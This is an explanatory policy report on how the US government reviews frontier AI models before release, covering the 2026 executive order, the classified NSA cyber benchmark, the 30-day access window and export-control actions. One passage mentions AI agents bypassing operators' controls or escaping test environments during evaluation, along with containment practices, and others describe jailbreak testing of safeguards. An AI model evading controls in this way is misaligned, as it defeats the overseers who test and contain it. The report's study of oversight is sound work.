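# Government review of frontier AI models before release, and whether it is onerous for companies

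## How the US government came to ask for early access to AI models

Since June 2026, the US government has asked AI developers to let federal agencies examine their most capable models before other outside organizations get them. Participation is formally voluntary, but critics say the arrangement amounts to licensing, and part of the industry argues that it costs companies too much. The government has not published its detailed rules for these reviews, so most public information about them comes from a short presidential order and press reports, many of which rely on unnamed officials.

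### Frontier models and the weeks before release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model that qualifies one year usually no longer does the next. To make one, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialized chips, often for months. This process adjusts billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the model can write, program and reason about problems.

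After this training and before release, the developer trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, builds filters around it, and tests what it can do. Much of this testing is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for ways to make the model misbehave or cause harm. Some customers may get an early version. Most American developers then release the model through their own servers, where they can monitor how people use it and cut off those who abuse it. Others release an open-weight model, meaning they publish the weights for anyone to download and run, and nobody can recall the weights afterward.

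During this interval the developer knows far more about the model than anyone else. A government might want that knowledge for defensive reasons. If a model is good at finding security holes in software, agencies with early access can search their own systems and repair them before criminals or foreign states have a comparable tool. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives roughly this rationale for pre-release review, but adds that a government that collects sensitive details about many models becomes a target for anyone who wants to steal them. Pre-deployment engagement is the general term for contact between developers and agencies before a release, whether through notice, access or testing.

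### The agencies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government's main civilian tester of AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and works through voluntary agreements with developers. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says CAISI's duties include leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. As of May 2026, Congress had given CAISI no permanent legal standing (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*).

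The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It belongs to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, and it can do its testing in secret. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, utilities and similar operators defend theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

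The Treasury is a less obvious member of this group. Fortune (2026) reported that its secretary, Scott Bessent, became central in the spring of 2026 because officials feared AI-assisted attacks could endanger the global financial system.

### The reporting duty of 2023

President Joe Biden took a different route to the same information: he made developers report it. On 30 October 2023 he signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), a long directive on AI. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to impose the duty within 90 days, under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents powers over private industry for the sake of national defense. Companies that were developing certain models, or intended to, had to tell the government "on an ongoing basis" about:

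- their current and planned training work, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and the physical and digital security around them;
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the dangers.

NIST was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and the possibility of a model replicating itself.

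The duty covered what the order called dual-use foundation models, which were broad models with at least tens of billions of parameters that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One example was enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Until Commerce set a better definition, the duty applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 mathematical operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

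The reporting section of Biden's executive order ties no report to a release date, sets no waiting period and gives no agency the power to hold a model back. Reuters' *Trump revokes Biden executive order on addressing AI risks* (2025) describes the requirement more strictly, as a duty to share safety-test results before release. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the order also did not impose consequences on companies that failed to comply. It called for paperwork and the disclosure of some closely guarded facts. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put the reports on a regular schedule and estimated the hours they would take.

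Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House gave its reasons a few days later in *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a fact sheet for a follow-up order. It wrote that Biden's order imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control over the development of AI" and created "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle private innovation. The fact sheet is good evidence of what the new administration believed about the burden, but hardly any evidence of how large the burden had been. It contains no cost estimate and no example of a model that came out late, and it does not separate the reporting duty from the rest of a very long order.

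Vice President JD Vance took the same position at the AI summit in Paris that February. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, he said that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety".

### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing continued after the change of government. CAISI, then the U.S. AI Safety Institute, had signed memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to the NIST announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. It planned to suggest safety improvements, in collaboration with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, pointed out that the memoranda were not legally binding.

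In January 2025 it was unclear whether the institute would continue. The Conference Board, a business research group, noted that the institute had a legal foundation separate from Biden's order, which probably helps explain why it survived the order's revocation. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Department announced the institute's new name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in the announcement that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware judged that the institute's work had changed much less than the tone.

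Two of the leading developers had already agreed to give the government early access nearly two years before the June 2026 order. Part of the testing would presumably have continued without the order, so any estimate of its burden on these companies should use the earlier agreements as the baseline.

### Mythos Preview and the change of policy

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not release it to the public. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, the company had briefed the American and British governments and published a 244-page system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic held the model back because it was skilled at breaking into software. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026)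 relayed the company's claim that Mythos had found serious security holes by the thousand, and that no major operating system or browser was free of them.

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the OpenBSD operating system and turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic gave access to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure, under a program named Project Glasswing. Biden's order had listed this kind of capability as a danger two and a half years earlier, but companies no longer had to report it.

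Accounts of what happened next inside the government are mostly anonymous. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes a call in April between Vance and the heads of the biggest AI companies. Vance was alarmed that such models could disrupt banks, hospitals and water plants in small towns whose governments had no means to cope. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to the model for themselves.

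Officials also asked Anthropic to delay giving Mythos to more companies. Anthropic planned to expand access from about 50 organizations to 120, according to Platformer. The White House cited security, and it also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing capacity to serve government customers as well. Anthropic denied that it lacked capacity. No formal process for such requests existed yet. Anthropic may not be a typical case, because the Pentagon had designated it a "supply chain risk" in March after a dispute over military use of its models. One part of the government was therefore trying to phase out Anthropic's products while another was trying to obtain them.

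By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). People at the top AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid harsher measures. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The NIST announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the model itself could do, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings. Within a week the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters'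 *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026).

The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* connects the deletion to a struggle over who should test frontier models. National security officials wanted the intelligence agencies to do it. Commerce officials objected that this would scare companies away from voluntary cooperation, and a third camp, close to the industry, feared that any regulation would slow American developers. Anonymous officials told E&E News that Bessent and Cairncross were also at odds over their roles. That rivalry may be one reason why so many agencies have a role in the process.

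Mythos's role in the change is less clear than most accounts suggest. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites one source as saying that a plan under discussion was in the works before the model appeared, and CAISI had been testing unreleased models since the Biden years. Mythos more likely sped up and enlarged an existing effort than started a new one. It also brought in senior people who had previously shown little interest in the subject or had been hostile to it.

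### The June 2026 order

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June, after calling off the signing of an earlier draft in May. It invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to any model whose cyber capabilities the NSA finds to be above a classified threshold, and it states that it is not intended to create a licensing requirement. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (2026) describes a fundamental shift away from the hands-off approach. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, takes the order as proof that the opponents of regulation were still in charge. Both readings are partly right, because officials had changed their minds about the danger but had not given themselves any new power to compel a company.

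Two months later, on 3 August, a White House official said that the administration had finalized the voluntary tests, but did not explain how it would measure or report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). In September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) found that the government had still not released the testing framework, which this report calls the August framework.

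Trump's order opens by stating that it will not stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation", and his White House had criticized Biden's order in much the same terms. Biden's order required companies to report information but did not affect when they could release a model. Under Trump's order, companies are asked to volunteer the model itself and some of their time. Those that take part have direct costs for staff, testing, security and paperwork. They also have a delay cost if the model reaches customers later than it otherwise would, because they lose revenue and may fall behind competitors. How large are these costs in practice, and does the engagement slow companies down?

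## How a review works, from first contact to release

The White House's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers model review only in section 3, which is about 300 words long. That section gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days to design the process. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST, among others. The section gives instructions only to officials, and lists things that developers "would be able to" do. The working details went into the unpublished August framework.

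To illustrate the steps, this section uses a hypothetical developer that plans to give a new model to a few outside organizations on 1 March and to everyone on 1 April.

### Asking whether the model is covered

The company starts the process by asking the government whether its model counts as a covered frontier model. Under section 3, it can ask while the model is still "under development", so our developer could ask in December, during training.

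The order doesn't list what the company hands over at this point. The company would presumably start with a description of the model and its own test results, then give a working version to the testers, who can't measure what the model can do without running it. The company receives a yes or a no in response.

Under Biden's reporting duty, a company could tell whether it was covered by counting the operations used in training. Now the threshold is a secret level of hacking skill, so a company can't work out the answer alone, though its own cyber tests may give it a good guess. A company near the frontier has to ask, but one well below it can probably assume it isn't covered.

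David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, reads the order as covering only models that represent a step change in cyber capability. On his reading, most new releases would leave the process at this step, including routine upgrades of models the government already knows. The NSA seems to want to see more models than that. In late August, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on the agency's key role in the new testing program and its wish for wide access.

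Both positions can be true. The NSA has to examine a model to learn that it falls below the threshold, so it could examine nearly every model and designate very few. The narrow reading would then be less reassuring for companies, because a developer whose model turns out not to be covered avoids the 30-day review window but has still prepared a version for testing and assigned people to answer questions.

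The order also sets no deadline for this first step, in which officials decide whether a model is covered. The 30 days apply to models that are already covered. The developer may lose no time if officials can work from an early version while it is still training and testing the model. But if they insist on something close to the final version, their total time with the model could exceed 30 days. This is an inference from the order's text, and the August framework may well contain a limit.

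Models also change late in development. More training, or improved software tools around the model, can make it better at hacking in February than it was in December. Section 3 has no rule on whether the developer should then ask again.

### The classified benchmark and the NSA Director

To decide whether a model is covered, the agencies use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that they score the same way for every model. A cyber benchmark might require a model to find a flaw in a program, write code that exploits it, or break into a practice network in several stages. The actual tasks are classified, so these are typical examples from the field.

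The secrecy has a decent rationale. As Hickok (2026) explains in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, it keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. Secrecy also keeps the test questions out of developers' training data, where they would make the scores meaningless. NIST has taken a similar precaution in its civilian work. In July it started a program that evaluates models on data it keeps from developers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

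The NSA Director makes the final decision, but the order's wording leaves some doubt about what that decision covers. One sentence directs the agencies to build the benchmark and "determine the threshold" for covered models. The next gives "such a determination" to the Director, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department representatives. On a strict reading, the Director sets the threshold, and the order does not specify who measures a particular model against it. Commentators generally assume that the Director does both, and it is hard to see who else would. The Treasury and NIST help build the benchmark, but the order does not list them among those the Director consults.

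The government is supposed to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models scored, but she notes that developers without security clearances may not. The engineers best able to fix a problem might therefore not be told what it is, and the company would have to route the work through the few employees who hold clearances.

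In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, a policy memo published by the Federation of American Scientists on 9 October 2026, Mingyan Liu objects to the NSA's double role. The agency helps set the standard and then judges whether a model meets it, and nobody outside the government can catch a mistake. Liu worries that the NSA could designate a model that doesn't warrant it, causing the developer delays and restrictions for no gain in security, or miss a dangerous model, which would then be released without the safeguards it needs.

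Liu also thinks companies have little reason to volunteer, because they can't examine the test or check whether the NSA treats their competitors the same way. The memo gives no example of a wrong or unequal decision, but an outsider would have great difficulty finding one, and there's no public evidence either way on whether any have occurred.

Her solution is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit or university-run laboratories that work mainly for government sponsors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI companies can't become their funders. She names four, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

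The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) contains the memo's full plan. The agencies would still write the benchmark. The Defense Department would then assign each model to a laboratory, and the developer would give that laboratory access. Staff there would run the tests on isolated computers, keep complete logs, and report for each standard whether the model "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or is "undetermined". The NSA Director would make the final decision after receiving the report. Cloud computing companies already go through a similar process when they sell to federal agencies. Independent assessors write the security report, and a government official decides whether to accept the risk.

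Liu concedes that this would add some time, mostly for coordination between agencies, but she gives no number of days. She suggests 20 to 30 staff-years for 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or about one staff-year per model. To finish that much work within 30 days, a laboratory would need about a dozen people working on nothing else. Liu calls her staffing estimate very general and hypothetical, so these figures are only a rough guide.

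The government would pay for the program. Liu suggests planning for $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Including computing infrastructure and report writing, the program would take 38 to 58 staff-years, less than 1 percent of the 6,053 that Congress currently allows the Defense Department to buy from such centers each year.

The plan fixes only part of the problem Liu describes. The laboratories would be independent of the developers, but her complaint was about the NSA, which belongs to the department that sponsors the laboratories. The agency would also still help set the standard and make the final decision. The plan would add a written technical record from outside the Director's office, which would make an arbitrary decision harder to defend. Whether developers would find that worth an extra handover probably depends on whether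 the laboratory's work fits within the time they already give the government. The plan also has no rule for an "undetermined" result, which could easily lead to another round of tests.

### Up to 30 days of access

Suppose our model is covered. The company can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The company plans to give the model to its first outside organizations on 1 March, so the window opens on 30 January at the earliest. The public release date of 1 April doesn't affect the window.

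Summaries of the order often omit this detail. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* says the period, which an earlier draft had set at 90 days, comes before "any wider release", which is roughly right. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's client note, says the government examines models before public release, which could suggest that a finished product is held back for a month while customers wait. If a company already planned to start with a small group of partners, the period can end well before the public would have received the model.

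The delay then falls on the partners. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, so if the June order had been in force, a full window would not have made the public wait any longer. It could have kept the model from those defenders for up to a month, unless Anthropic had brought the government in earlier. Such a delay would work against one of the order's main purposes, which is to help defenders.

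The text has no provision for a company that wants to skip the partners and release to everyone at once. The sensible reading is that the 30 days would then come before the public release, which could delay it by a full month.

The order limits the window to thirty days and sets no minimum. It has no procedure for extending the window or for ending it early when the testers are done. The window is counted back from a date the company chooses, which gives the company some control. It can schedule the window to overlap with its own final tests, but it can lose that advantage if its schedule slips or if the agencies want a version that isn't ready yet.

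The order doesn't define "access" either. It could mean that officials log in to a model running on the company's computers, or that the company puts a copy of the weights in a government facility. With a login, the weights, which are the company's most valuable file, stay on its own computers, but the company may be able to see what the testers type, which is a problem if the questions are classified. A copy in a government facility would let the NSA keep its questions private, but it would also create a second place from which the model could be stolen.

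For this reason the access comes with conditions. The order calls for "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The condition on use may matter most to a developer, since it could determine whether an intelligence agency may only test the model or may also use it in its operations. The public text leaves all of these terms to negotiation. It also states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government. A company whose secrets leaked would therefore have to rely on a separate contract or another law. Its lawyers will want to settle the terms before giving the government access, and for a first-time participant that could take longer than the testing.

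During the window, the government can test the model and also use it to search its own systems for security flaws. Another part of the order created a clearinghouse under the Treasury, in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm the ones they find and distribute fixes. IAPS, a policy institute, describes it as a hub for keeping these efforts from interfering with one another. A month of early access to a model like Mythos could be quite valuable to the clearinghouse.

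The agencies' ability to use the time well is less certain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated copy of the order that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce since 2025, and that the president's 2027 budget would cut its funding by another $707 million. A good model can find a flaw in minutes, but people still have to write, test and install the repair. Without enough staff, the window will probably run its full length and leave known flaws unfixed.

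### What testers do, and how long it takes

CAISI was already testing models with their safeguards reduced or removed before June, so the government had existing work to build on. This is standard when testing for dangerous capabilities, because if a model refuses to attack a network, the tester can't tell whether it is able to. The developer has to prepare a second version of the model for these tests and protect it from theft.

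Testers also examine the safeguards. Liu expects reviews to cover both the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses and whether its protections survive repeated jailbreaking, which means phrasing requests so that the model drops its refusals. A thorough review of our developer's model would therefore need a version without protections to test that ability and the version customers will get to test the safeguards.

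The tests can go wrong in ways that ordinary software tests don't, because AI agents may bypass their operators' controls. The NSA, CISA and NIST have issued ten voluntary practices for when this happens during training or evaluation, ExecutiveGov reports. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming containment before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. The document draws partly on CAISI's experience of running secure tests. (It calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, following an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.) If a model escaped its test environment during a review, testers following these practices would stop until they understood what had happened. The June order doesn't specify whether the 30 days would keep running.

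Much less is public about how long testers have had with each model. CAISI had reported about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since its first agreements. That figure includes models that were already on the market, and because tests can overlap, it is a poor guide to how long each one takes. But it suggests that CAISI can handle a fair number of models.

Liu is more doubtful, arguing that CAISI has a very limited budget and may not have the staff to complete enough evaluations at the 30-day pace she believes the order requires. The order actually limits how long the government has a covered model before the partners do, rather than setting a pace for evaluations. It also assumes that someone has already established that the model is covered. Her practical concern is still sound, because a small team that faces three launches in the same month will either hurry or make someone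 wait.

The UK's AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, also tests models before release. According to Politico, a request was made in September 2026 that US agencies test new models before the British institute does.

This could affect a developer's schedule. Two institutes working at the same time take only as long as the slower one, but if one has to wait for the other, their times add up unless the company starts the American review correspondingly earlier. The request also fits the wording of the June order fairly well. Under the order, the government gets a covered model before "other trusted partners", and a foreign institute with early access might count as one of those. No public text confirms that officials read it that way.

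### Choosing the trusted partners

By late February our developer has a list of organizations it would like to give the model to. The order lets it "collaborate with the Federal Government" in choosing them, with the stated purpose of promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order also lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get access to covered models where appropriate, though a developer would not normally think of these customers first.

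The company submits a proposed list of partners, presumably with its reasons, and is supposed to agree on a final list with the government. This makes discussions like the one in the spring over wider access to Mythos an official part of the process. But the order doesn't set criteria for choosing partners, the number of partners, or a procedure for resolving disagreements, and it doesn't name the agency that represents the government.

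Liu argues that early access to the most powerful model gives an organization an advantage over its competitors, so the government will in effect help to pick winners. Without published criteria, she says, places may go to firms that already know the right officials or the right developer, and smaller infrastructure companies may miss out. Hickok objects that an intelligence agency will help decide which outside organizations get privileged access to the world's most capable models.

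The worry about favoritism has a precedent. CISA set up its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative in 2021 to bring government and industry together, but never published clear criteria for membership. According to the Federation of American Scientists, most of the first members were large cloud and security companies such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and CrowdStrike. CISA's own advisory committee later told it to explain how others could join.

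Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners after a period of public comment. An organization would have to:

- show a real record in a critical infrastructure sector and a specific use for the model;
- have enough security to protect its access;
- produce a public benefit that matches the commercial advantage it gains;
- log its use of the model and take responsibility for it.

Anyone doing business with the developer could still be selected, but not for that reason. She estimates a one-time cost of $2.5 million, plus under $1 million a year to keep the criteria up to date. This looks like the easier of her two proposals to adopt. It wouldn't add a step to any review, and it might shorten some, because a developer could check its list against the criteria before showing it to anyone. But comparing public benefit with commercial advantage would be hard, because few companies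 could put a number on either.

The choice of partners matters to the developer because early customers bring in revenue, find bugs, and may sign long contracts. A discussion about which customers may go first is also harder to plan around than a 30-day window.

### Wider release

The partners get the model on 1 March, a month before its public release on 1 April. The order lets the company choose the release date. Section 3 requires no waiting period between partner access and public release, and no certificate or approval at the end, which is consistent with its disclaimer of any licensing requirement.

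The process is weakest when the testers find something alarming on day 28. The order gives them no formal way to ask for more time, and it gives the company no standard for judging whether the request is reasonable. The two sides would have to work it out informally. A company might agree to a delay because the testers are right, because it sells to the government, or because it fears something worse. Outsiders couldn't tell which reason applied, since in each case they would see only a launch that came a little later than expected.

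Outsiders may not learn that a review took place. Hickok notes that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. A hospital that buys the model in April can't look up whether the NSA examined it in February. The company gains less from taking part because it has trouble advertising a test whose questions and results are secret.

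### The August framework

The agencies met their 1 August deadline, and the White House planned to discuss the result with companies on 4 August, according to *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the document or when companies would start using it.

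The order had directed officials to design the framework "with AI developers". But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing people familiar with the plans, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before the meeting. The companies may still have contributed ideas earlier. The same report said the framework would probably mirror the evaluations already under way. If so, the established developers were facing a more formal version of a process they already knew.

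Axios reported on 4 August that the government would not publish the document. Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds, citing that report, that the government would not reveal which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use, or who the trusted partners are. The article strongly attacks the secrecy but concedes that some details of the tests should stay classified because they could help attackers. It argues that definitions and general criteria could be public without that risk. This seems right, since publishing the procedure, the deadlines and the legal terms would help companies prepare for a review without revealing any test questions.

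Two further elements of the framework are known only from press reports. One exempts open-weight models from the whole process. The exemption may reflect a practical difficulty, since a staged release to chosen partners makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download. But it fits badly with the aim of the reviews, because nobody can recall an open-weight model if a danger turns up after release. It also gives a developer that dislikes the process a reason to publish its weights, though avoiding a month of testing this way would mean giving away an expensive model.

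The other element is limits on how a company's own staff may use a model while it is under review. These could be more burdensome than the window itself. AI developers use their newest models to write code and help research the next ones, often well before release. Restricting that work would slow the company down even if the product came out on time, and a comparison of launch dates would not show the loss. How much this matters depends on details that can be confirmed only from the text, such as whether the limits cover all employees or only certain uses, and whether they begin with the first inquiry or with the 30 days.

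The process is harder for companies that weren't briefed. Semafor noted that they could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in to rules they hadn't read. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published. A small developer has to find out what the process involves before it can budget for security measures or legal work, while its large competitors can call the officials who briefed them.

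CBS News found the text still unpublished on 10 September, and there has been no public sign of a release since. The administration's more visible work has moved to a separate one-page accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring describe its approach as corporate self-policing, with internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations. At a later meeting, the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These obligations are to auditors and boards, and they don't replace the June process or explain how it works.

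## Whether a company can decline

No law requires a developer to take part in a review under the June 2026 order, and the order sets no penalty for refusing. But federal agencies have other powers over AI companies. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of these powers in a way that took two Anthropic models off the market. A developer that wants to decline a review therefore has to consider what else the government could do to it.

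### What the order does and doesn't allow

Under section 3(c), nobody may read the section on model reviews as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The order doesn't prohibit such a requirement, though Axios, relaying a White House official's view in July, described it as doing so. Section 5(a) also preserves every power that agencies already had under other laws, so if the Commerce Department could lawfully restrict a model before 2 June, it could still do so afterward.

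A president can direct federal officials by executive order, but to impose duties on private companies he needs a power that comes from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Supreme Court enforced this rule in 1952, after President Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. Biden's reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act. The June 2026 order cites no statute, only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". That is enough for inviting developers to take part, but it would be a weak basis for fining them or ordering them to hold a model back.

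Congress would probably have to say explicitly that an agency can decide which AI models may go on sale. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear statutory language before they let an agency claim a new power of great economic and political importance, and this power would probably qualify. The First Amendment is another obstacle, because courts are suspicious of rules that make people get official permission before they publish something. Courts have not settled how far First Amendment protection extends to a model's weights. A licensing law with clear standards and quick access to a judge could well survive a challenge, but an improvised scheme would be less likely to.

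### Export controls, procurement and requests

Export controls restrict what American companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The bureau can write public rules, but it can also require a single company to get a license for a certain kind of export by sending it a confidential "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect at once, with no public comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China.

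The rules also cover "deemed exports". Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States legally counts as exporting it to that person's home country. This matters to AI developers because many of their researchers are foreign nationals.

The reach of these powers over AI models is disputed. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, published by the national security law site Lawfare, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes between a model's weights, its answers, and access to it. The weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's own foreign staff. Some answers might count as controlled information, for example if they helped someone build tools for cyberattacks. Controlling access is the hardest to justify. Export controls have not traditionally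 applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

None of this gives the Commerce Department a general power to decide what Americans may use. If a developer could reliably tell its American users from its foreign ones, it could in principle keep serving the Americans.

Under procurement law, the government can refuse to buy a company's products and can forbid its contractors to use them in government work, but it can't stop sales to anyone else. It can also write its demands into contracts. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to make sure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no vendor can disable an AI system the military depends on, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*.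 The government could presumably also require a developer that wants its business to give testers early access.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how far procurement powers can go. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the company had a $200 million Pentagon contract and refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that it allow "all lawful use". When Anthropic wouldn't agree, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated it a supply chain risk on 3 March 2026. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

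Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. On 27 August a federal district court in California set aside one of them, because the statute behind it requires sabotage or subversion by an adversary. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. HSF Kramer reported that Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November.

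This dispute was about the terms of military use, and Anthropic had not refused a pre-release review. The appeals court's reasoning still matters for other developers, because it held that Anthropic "manipulated" its product, within the meaning of the statute, by training the model not to perform certain tasks, and every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the ruling could let the government use a power traditionally associated with hostile or compromised suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions hinder it. A developer with little defense business has less to fear from the ruling than one whose largest customers are military contractors.

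Officials can also make requests that a company can legally ignore. The pressure to comply comes from what the company thinks will happen if it refuses. In both of the cases that follow, officials reportedly started with a request.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

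At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, wherever they were. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

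Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies it as an "is informed" letter and calls its legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality and named no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology.

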